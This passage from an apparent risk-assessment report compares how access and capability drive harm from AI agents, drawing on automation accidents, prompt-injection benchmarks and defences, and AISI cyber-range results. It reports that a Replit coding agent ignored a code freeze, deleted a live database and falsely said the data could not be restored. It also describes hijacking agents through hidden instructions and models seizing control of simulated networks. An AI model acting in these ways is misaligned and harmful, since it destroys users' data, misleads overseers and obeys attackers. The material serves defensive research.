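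The payment tool is R4 because a tool gets the class of its worst effect. The company could add a rule that lowers payments to R3 when the recipient is on a list of established suppliers that the assistant cannot edit. Under the suggested policy, the assistant would still have to ask before paying an established supplier and could never pay anyone else on its own, so neither class permits what setting C was designed to do.

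If approving every payment is too slow, the bank could hold each one for a day and let the company cancel it, which would move payments from A9 towards A8. With the existing limits and two days to notice a problem, the company could cancel the second day's payments but not the first day's:

maximum loss = payment limit × payments per day × (days until detection − days on hold)

= $10,000 × 50 × (2 − 1)

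= $500,000

A two-day hold would reduce the maximum to zero, provided the company notices within two days and the assistant cannot shorten the hold. If false ledger entries delayed detection by a week, most of the holds would expire before anyone knew to cancel the payments.

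## Simple automated systems that did great harm through wide access

Accidents provide evidence of actual harm, while the published scores for scope and reversibility depend on people's judgement of what might go wrong. Some of the worst accidents involved automated systems far simpler than an AI agent, which followed fixed rules and could not plan or recognise that a situation made no sense. If these systems did great harm, high capability is not necessary for it. It is harder to establish whether their access was enough to explain the harm.

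### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the internet. It could only find other computers, get into them and start another copy of itself, and it did not damage files.

The Morris worm began on one computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The US appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 listed four ways the worm reached other computers: a bug in a mail program, a bug in a program that gave out information about users, a feature that let users of one trusted machine enter another without a password, and password guessing. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* explains that many machines ran related versions of the Unix operating system. The same flaws therefore let the worm into thousands of them.

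Morris had tried to limit the copying. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, and usually stopped if it did. But he worried that administrators would keep the worm out by faking a positive result, so he made it install another copy one time in seven regardless. He badly underestimated how often the copies would contact the same machine. An infected machine contacted 70 times would gain about ten extra copies, each looking for more machines.

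By the next morning, administrators were finding dozens or hundreds of unexplained processes on their computers, and new ones appeared faster than they could remove them. Restarting a machine helped for only a few minutes. A friend of Morris's sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late. The disruption lasted days. Spafford calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

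Strictly limiting the worm to one copy per machine would have prevented most of the overload, but not the spread. To stop the spread, administrators would have had to fix the bugs and remove the trusted connections between machines. Nobody had granted the worm access to those machines. Its contextual capabilities covered one computer, but its reachable capabilities covered thousands because a fixed list of tricks was enough to get into them.

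### Knight Capital's trading router

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. SMARS did not choose what to buy or sell, but it had a direct connection to the market and could place orders that put Knight's own money at risk.

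Knight settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the events of 1 August 2012 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), the trouble began with Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg needed a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again.

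In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. It lost more than $460 million on these trades.

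Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not linked it to any control that could block orders. At the average pace that morning, the positions would have passed that limit in under a second. Enforcing the limit could have reduced the loss, and would also have given Knight a figure to use in a maximum-loss calculation.

The people watching could not act fast enough. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

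Knight's compliance staff had earlier listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. An assessor who lists an agent's limits could easily make the same mistake, and should ask which failures each limit would stop. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

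### Boeing's MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up. It did not need their approval, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

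Each Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, an automated flight-control system, used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had set it wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. The aircraft hit the sea within 12 minutes of take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

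MCAS had more power over the aircraft than Boeing first intended. In the original design, it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if a separate measurement of acceleration also indicated a steep manoeuvre. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition. The maximum applied to each activation, so if a pilot corrected the movement and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could move the stabiliser again five seconds later.

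Boeing relied on the pilots to stop a fault. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds, although one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The airline then put the aircraft back into service with the faulty sensor.

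Before US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now act only once each time the nose rises too far, and it cannot push harder than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. The first change gives the software better information, while the other two restrict what it can do to the aircraft. Boeing introduced all three together, so later flights cannot show how much each one contributes to safety.

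### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt harmed people through letters and debt notices. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual income records from the tax office. When the two didn't match, it sent the person a letter requesting an explanation. If the person didn't reply or left gaps, it filled in the missing figures by dividing the annual income evenly across fortnights. It could then issue a debt notice and, in many cases, add a 10% recovery fee.

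The averaging was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other 13. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software would wrongly count $1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the scheme's averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law.

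Under the earlier process, the department found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year but investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, because staff had to do it by hand. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many. Automation removed the limit that the cost of staff time had placed on how many people the department could pursue, and nobody set a new one. The department also stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers and left welfare recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years before.

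*Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, puts the scheme's illegitimate debts at about $1.73 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. According to the report, the government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million. Some people went without food or took their own lives, according to The New Daily's (2026) coverage of a further $548.5 million settlement. The scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion.

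The harm continued for years after the first warnings. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after heavy public criticism. That April, Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process broke the law.

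IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". But adding people back would not have been enough, because someone who follows a faulty rule does not independently check it. In Robodebt's first year, before the online system was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 cases. Requiring actual fortnightly pay records before issuing a debt would have prevented the averaging error, and limiting the number of notices would have reduced the number of people it affected.

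Robodebt is also the case in which the software accounts for the least of the harm. Lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not comply with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The software carried out a policy that officials had chosen. Its access to tax records and permission to issue debts let them apply that policy to hundreds of thousands of people.

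### A faulty update and an early AI agent

Software with wide access can do harm even when it makes no decisions. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a program that runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a small data file that made the program read memory it should not have. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could not start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Far fewer computers would have crashed if CrowdStrike had tried the file on a small group of customers first instead of sending it to all of them at once.

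A year later, an AI agent built on a large language model caused a much smaller accident. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from the company Replit to build an application. He had told it to stop making changes, but it ran commands that deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he later did. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

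Unlike the older systems, which followed fixed rules, Replit's agent used a language model to choose its commands. Engineers therefore could not have traced the deletion to a faulty line of code, and the same agent might not have deleted the database on another attempt. The agent could also mislead the user about the damage. If Lemkin had believed its claim that the data could not be recovered, he might have lost data that was still available.

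The freeze existed only in the instructions given to Replit's agent, and the database still accepted the agent's delete commands. The agent was far more capable than the other systems in this section, yet it did the least damage, partly because it could reach only one small project's data and partly because the data could be restored. No official inquiry examined the incident. The public account comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and the company's replies, along with the agent's own explanations, which are poor evidence of why it acted that way.

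### Missing limits and ignored warnings

The five older cases involved very different technologies, but each lacked an effective limit on speed or total effect:

| System | Limit on speed or total effect | Independent check | Time until people stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | One copy per machine, ignored one time in seven | None | Days |
| Knight's router | $2 million limit that could not block orders | None comparing orders sent with orders received | About 45 minutes |
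| MCAS | 2.5 degrees per activation, with repeated activations allowed | Second sensor present but not compared | 135 days from the first crash to the US grounding |
| Robodebt | None on the number of debts | Employers' pay records no longer requested | More than four years |
| CrowdStrike update | No gradual release | Automatic check that failed to catch the fault | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, longer to repair computers |

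A single fault in a shared component could cause harm in many places. The worm could use the same bugs on thousands of machines, and CrowdStrike's customers all received the same file. Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS design, so the Lion Air crash revealed a danger to the whole fleet. Robodebt applied one averaging rule to everyone. A company that runs a hundred agents on the same model and payment tool should therefore not expect their mistakes to be independent. If one misreads a new invoice format, the others probably will too.

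In several of these accidents, people had clear warnings of the fault well before anyone stopped the system. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The crew on the flight before Lion Air 610 reported problems. Large numbers of welfare recipients complained about Robodebt.

In setting C, an assessor can measure this delay by reporting a fake problem late on a Friday and timing how long the company takes to suspend the assistant's payments.

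### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow began *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In it he tried to explain why some technologies keep having accidents despite careful design, and he described two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little delay, so a fault spreads before people can intervene.

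Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will occasionally have serious accidents that no single failure explains. He called these accidents "normal" because the structure of the system makes them unavoidable, not because they are frequent. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people usually have time to work around a fault. In a tightly coupled but simple system, such as a dam, they can at least foresee most of the ways it might fail.

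The Knight accident fits the theory closely. An unused function, a counter moved seven years earlier, a reused signal and a missed server were each fairly harmless alone. Together they caused a fault that the engineers did not understand, and their attempt to fix it made it worse. Trading was so fast that they had no time to learn from the mistake.

The theory explains the other cases less well. Robodebt did harm without any surprising interaction, since the averaging did what its designers intended, and the process was slow enough that people could have stopped it at many points. Each MCAS crash began with a single faulty reading, although the pilots also had to deal with several confusing warnings at once. Perrow himself thought most accidents come from ordinary component failures and bad management rather than complex interactions.

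Other researchers have challenged Perrow's conclusion that such accidents are unavoidable. Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews, which ran complex and dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a readiness to let junior staff halt an operation. Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, are also hard to measure, so after an accident people may assume that the system had both.

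Still, the theory gives a reason to treat access as a risk factor separate from capability. Complexity and coupling depend on how parts connect, and a part does not have to be intelligent to set off an accident. Each new connection also adds more possible interactions than the last. An agent connected to 3 systems has 3 pairs of systems that might affect each other, while an agent connected to 10 has 45. Most pairs will be harmless, but someone has to check them, and some dangerous combinations involve more than two systems.

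Loosening the coupling, for example with a one-day hold on payments in setting C, may be easier than reducing the complexity. Perrow warned that safety devices can add complexity, so a simple delay or spending cap may be safer than a monitoring system with its own connections to the ledger and the bank.

### Weighing the cases

These cases are well known because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often simple systems with wide access cause harm. Banks run automatic payments, factories run robots and airliners fly on autopilot every day, mostly without serious accidents. Five disasters would mean a risk of 1 in 200,000 per system if there were a million such systems, but 1 in 10 if there were only fifty, and the accident reports would be the same in both cases.

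Knight's router normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and on most days nothing went seriously wrong, even though it had the same kind of market access as when it later lost the firm $460 million. Smaller failures are much less likely to become public. In October 2011, another Knight system lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left it running on test data. The SEC described that loss in its order on the $460 million loss.

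Prevention looks easier in hindsight than it would have been. Investigators who know that a technician missed a server can name the check that would have caught the mistake, but before the accident, Knight would have had to decide which of many possible faults to check for. This is another reason to prefer limits that work whatever the cause, such as a firm-wide cap on unwanted positions.

The selection of cases matters less for the narrower claim that great harm does not require high capability, because one clear case is enough to establish it. Knight's router could not plan, deceive anyone or seek more access, yet it lost more than $460 million. An assessor therefore cannot justify wide access by arguing that an agent's model is too weak to be dangerous.

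Low competence was often part of the cause in these cases, so they do not support the stronger claim that access alone made the systems dangerous. Power Peg could not count the shares it had traded. MCAS could not detect an implausible sensor reading, even though a second sensor on the same aircraft gave a different one. The software behind Robodebt could not distinguish steady work from seasonal work. A more competent system with the same access might have avoided each of these mistakes.

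On the morning of the accident, all eight of Knight's servers had the same connection to the market and received the same kind of orders, but at first only the one with the old code went wrong. Since their access was the same, the difference in software explains why that server failed. The failure cost so much because the server could send orders to the live market. If the router had been able to write only to a test system, the same old code would have produced a long list of orders with no financial effect.

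In Robodebt, the department used the same averaging method when staff processed 100,000 cases by hand and when it planned 783,000 interventions through the online system. The method changed little, but the software was allowed to apply it without staff, so the same error could reach far more people. The comparison is rough because the department also changed its letters and the way people supplied evidence.

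The Morris worm shows most clearly that skill can add to the danger. It started with access to a single networked computer, as thousands of harmless programs did. It spread only because Morris had built in four ways to break into other machines.

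## Changing the access while keeping the model the same

Nobody can rerun Knight's accident with less access to see how much of the harm would remain. With an AI agent, researchers can make that comparison by keeping the model fixed, changing its tools or permissions, and repeating the same tasks. For a model m and two levels of access, a and a′:

effect of access on harm = harm(m, a′) − harm(m, a)

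They also have to count the tasks the agent completes, because an agent with no tools would do little harm but also little work.

### One model with two harnesses

A model's score on a capability test also depends on its harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its choices. In September 2026, the benchmark organisation ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

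The harnesses differed in how much Astra could remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue.

The two headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting. The full results separate the two effects:

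| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 to 81 points. Changing the effort moved the score a lot with the Standard harness but only about three points with the Provider Adapter.

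OpenAI had offered an explanation in July after testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise these features because it sells the service that includes them, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra also found a large gain.

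A score therefore measures a model together with its set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison changed both the model and the harness. An assessor could also underestimate what an agent can do by relying on a test with a basic harness when the company plans to run the model in a better one.

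Memory is a borderline case of access, since neither harness connected Astra to anything outside the games. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a real additional tool, a sandbox where it could run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter.

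### Inherent and tool-based capabilities

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an AI's inherent capabilities from extrinsic ones, which it gains through external tools. Inherent capabilities may come from deliberate training or emerge unintentionally. Their risks increase with more training data and computing power, and with additional kinds of input and output, such as audio. The risks from extrinsic capabilities increase when the tools become more capable or the AI has more connections to them.

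For the accounts assistant in setting C, reading an invoice is an inherent capability and releasing a payment is an extrinsic one. If the bank adds instant foreign transfers to its payment service, the assistant may gain an extrinsic capability even though nobody has retrained the model. A company that repeats its safety tests only when it changes the model would miss this change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that affordances and deployment context receive less systematic attention as sources of risk.

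The distinction between access and capability is blurry because most tool-based capabilities also require skill. Astra's maze programs needed both a sandbox and the ability to write code. Keeping the model fixed in an experiment avoids having to work out how much each contributed, because the model's skill is the same in both conditions.

### How AgentDojo measures attacks

AgentDojo, which supplied some of the runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments, for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each environment has a list of user tasks and a list of attackers' goals, and each pairing of a task with a goal is one security case:

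(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while a hidden message tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker. The most effective wording tested was written as if it came from the user and asked the agent to carry out the attacker's goal before the original task.

AgentDojo reports how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often it achieves the attacker's goal. It checks the results with ordinary code because a language model acting as judge might also follow the hidden instructions.

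The attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed but not how large they are. If the attacker's goal were to receive any payment, an agent that sent $100 would count the same as one that sent $10,000.

### Taking away unneeded tools

The simplest restriction Debenedetti and colleagues tested is a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model chooses the tools it needs for the user's task, and the software withholds the rest. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. Without a defence, the same type of attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases in one experiment and 57.7% in another. Under attack, the agent completed 56.3% of user tasks with the filter and 50.0% without it.

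The filter works well because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs the agent to send or change something. In 17% of cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has a payment tool to pay a bill can be made to send money to the attacker with the same tool. The filter also fails when the agent cannot choose its tools in advance, such as when the user asks it to do whatever an email says.

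### Checking each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits what an agent can do with each tool as well as which tools it has. In the paper's example, an agent has to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Progent's rules let the agent read 20 recent emails and send Slack messages only to the user, so software outside the model blocks the forwarding. The agent then continues with the summary.

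A language model writes these rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether a change would allow anything new. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect automatically, while those that loosen them need approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes loosened the rules.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model throughout, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi, He and colleagues got this result even though they automatically approved every loosening of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3% when there was no attack, but rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack.

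On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tool had a name and description similar to a legitimate tool's, so the model writing the rules allowed it.

### Separating plans from untrusted data

CaMeL, another design from 2025, also changes which part of the agent reads outside data. One language model plans the task from the user's request alone, while a second reads the untrusted data but has no tools (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). Separate software labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels before every tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A hidden instruction in an invoice might therefore change the amount the second model reports, but it could not add another payment to the plan.

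CaMeL stops attacks very effectively but may prevent a lot of legitimate work. When *AgentSys* (2026) compared defences on AgentDojo using GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero. It also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 63.5% to 30.0%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The planning model has to write a program for the task before it sees any of the data, so the loss would probably be smaller with a current model than with GPT-4o-mini.

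*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps sensitive data away from the model. The agent receives a short summary and a reference number. A separate program, the only one that can act on the outside world, fills in the data later. It carries out only the exact request approved under the company's rules, so if the agent changes the recipient after approval, the program refuses the request.

The table gives the AgentDojo results before and after each restriction, with the CaMeL figures from *AgentSys*:

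| Restriction | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | 54.0% → 61.3% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% | 48.3% → 33.4% |
| SecureClaw | GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% | 47.2% → 56.6% |

Results without a defense differ between studies even for the same model, so the changes within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Progent tests access more cleanly than CaMeL because it leaves the agent's design unchanged. CaMeL splits the work between two models, which may explain some of the lost tasks.

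*Kairos* (2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's external effects while the task continues. On open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded in 1.7% of cases. Without an attack, the agent completed 51.7% of these tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. Under attack, it completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, because later steps sometimes depended on an effect that the system was still holding.

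### Testing an agent that always obeys the attacker

In these experiments the model sometimes ignores the hidden instructions on its own, so the results partly reflect the model's resistance. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) removed that influence by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run, after the agent's first legitimate call. The test treats the model as fully hijacked.

Muruaga's system checks each request against the user's declared task and the agent's previous actions, so it can block harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider. In the four AgentDojo environments, the success rate for data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. The rate fell from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation and from 38.6% to 4.0% for destruction. The restrictions reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and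 13.9 in another. Muruaga designed both the system and the test, so these figures need independent confirmation.

Restrictions can stop a hijacked model because the model only writes requests, and other software decides whether to carry them out. As Muruaga argues, an agent with no way to contact outsiders cannot send them a document, whatever instructions it reads. In setting B, a fraudster's email might convince the accounts assistant to pay a false invoice, but the assistant has no payment tool.

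These experiments show that access affects risk even when capability stays the same. With the same model, narrower permissions prevented most of the attacks that had succeeded before. Muruaga's test is the most direct evidence because it also held the model's response to the attack constant. The experiments do not measure how much difference a better model would make with the same tools.

An agent can still cause harm through people who act on what it writes. In setting A, hidden text in an invoice could lead the assistant to put a fraudster's account number in a draft, and the bookkeeper might then send money to that account. Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not address attacks that change only what an agent writes.

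### Fixed attacks and older models

Most of these tests used attacks that researchers had written in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against one designed to defeat it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests this by generating attacks for each target. The generated attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases against a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with a filter meant to detect hidden instructions. The fixed attack succeeded less often than that even when the model had no defence.

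The filter in that test examined text and did not limit access, so the result does not show that permission rules would fail the same way. Shi, He and colleagues tried three kinds of attack designed to make Progent loosen its own rules, which raised attack success only slightly. A determined attacker would have more time and could try many more approaches.

The risk also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an undefended agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% of the time when the user specified everything. Open tasks are also the hardest to write narrow permissions for, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will need.

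The results may not carry over to current models either. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that a standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against two current models in 20 banking cases each, even without a defence. This is weak evidence of safety, since an attack that works 10% of the time would fail in all 20 cases about one time in eight. A strict list of permitted actions did reduce the share of tasks completed, from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

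Finally, the agents in these tests pursued the attacker's goal with the tools they already had. They did not try to widen their access by looking for passwords, persuading someone to loosen the rules or searching for a flaw in the software that checked their requests. The experiments therefore show how restrictions change an agent's contextual capabilities, but they are much weaker evidence about its reachable capabilities.

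A company can run a similar comparison on its own agent. For setting C, an assessor could build a test copy with 50 genuine invoices and ten fake emails announcing a supplier's new bank account. The assistant would process everything twice, first with permission to pay any account and then with permission to pay only established suppliers. Each time, the assessor would count the fraudulent payments made and the genuine invoices paid. Some of the genuine invoices should come from new suppliers, to measure how many legitimate payments the restriction blocks. The assessor could also leave a password for the supplier list in the mailbox, to see whether the assistant uses it to add an account.

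## Changing the model while keeping the access the same

A company can make an agent more dangerous without giving it any new access. Suppose the company upgrades the model in setting B and leaves the mailbox, the ledger tool and all permissions unchanged. The old model read the email containing the live ledger's password and did nothing with it, but the new model might recognise what the password opens. The assessor's list of tools would be the same after the upgrade, yet the assistant could now reach the live ledger.

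This is the strongest objection to rating access separately. The same access allows more in more capable hands, so a rating of access may mean little until someone names the model. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues had only a thought experiment to support the point. By December 2026, researchers had put several models through the same environments, which lets an assessor look at the opposite comparison to the one in the AgentDojo experiments. The access a stays fixed, and the model changes from m to m′:

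effect of the model on harm = harm(m′, a) − harm(m, a)

The result can be negative, since a better model in setting C might stop misplacing decimal points. The objection concerns cases where the result is large and positive.

### Four routes to wider effects

A more capable model may combine permitted actions in ways nobody foresaw. The password hidden in a payment reference in setting C is an example, and it requires no new access.

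A more capable model may also get people to act for it. The assistant in setting A has no tools, but the bookkeeper can release payments, and a persuasive enough draft could lead the bookkeeper to release the wrong payment.

A third route is to gain further access, for example by finding a password or a software flaw. This enlarges the reachable set even though the starting access stays the same.

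Finally, a better model may be faster or cheaper to run. If it takes an hour to do something that took its predecessor a week, the company has less time to notice what it is doing. If it is cheaper, someone can run more copies.

Different limits block different ways of causing harm. For example, the bank's cap on payments holds however cleverly the assistant combines its actions, but it won't stop the assistant from misleading a bookkeeper who can pay from another account.

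### Gaining access inside simulated networks

Most of the evidence on obtaining access comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has different models attack the same simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. Each attack starts with the intruder already connected to the network, so every model begins with the same access.

One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while the company's stronger Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. No AI system had finished the range before, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In a later round, Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts,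 according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Strong models seem to differ less on short, separate tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's average pass rates on expert-level tasks as 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between two successes and six.

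A simple model suggests why a modest gain in skill can produce a large gain in reach. Suppose an agent needs 32 steps in a row and succeeds at each with probability p, independently and without retries:

chance of finishing = p³²

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

The figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and agents retry. But they show how a company could conclude that a model's access is safe after watching the model fail for a year, even though one upgrade could make the same access unsafe.

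AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, gives a cleaner comparison. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with protections such as encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents started on a machine with a network connection but no login credentials for the company's systems. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further help.

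| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

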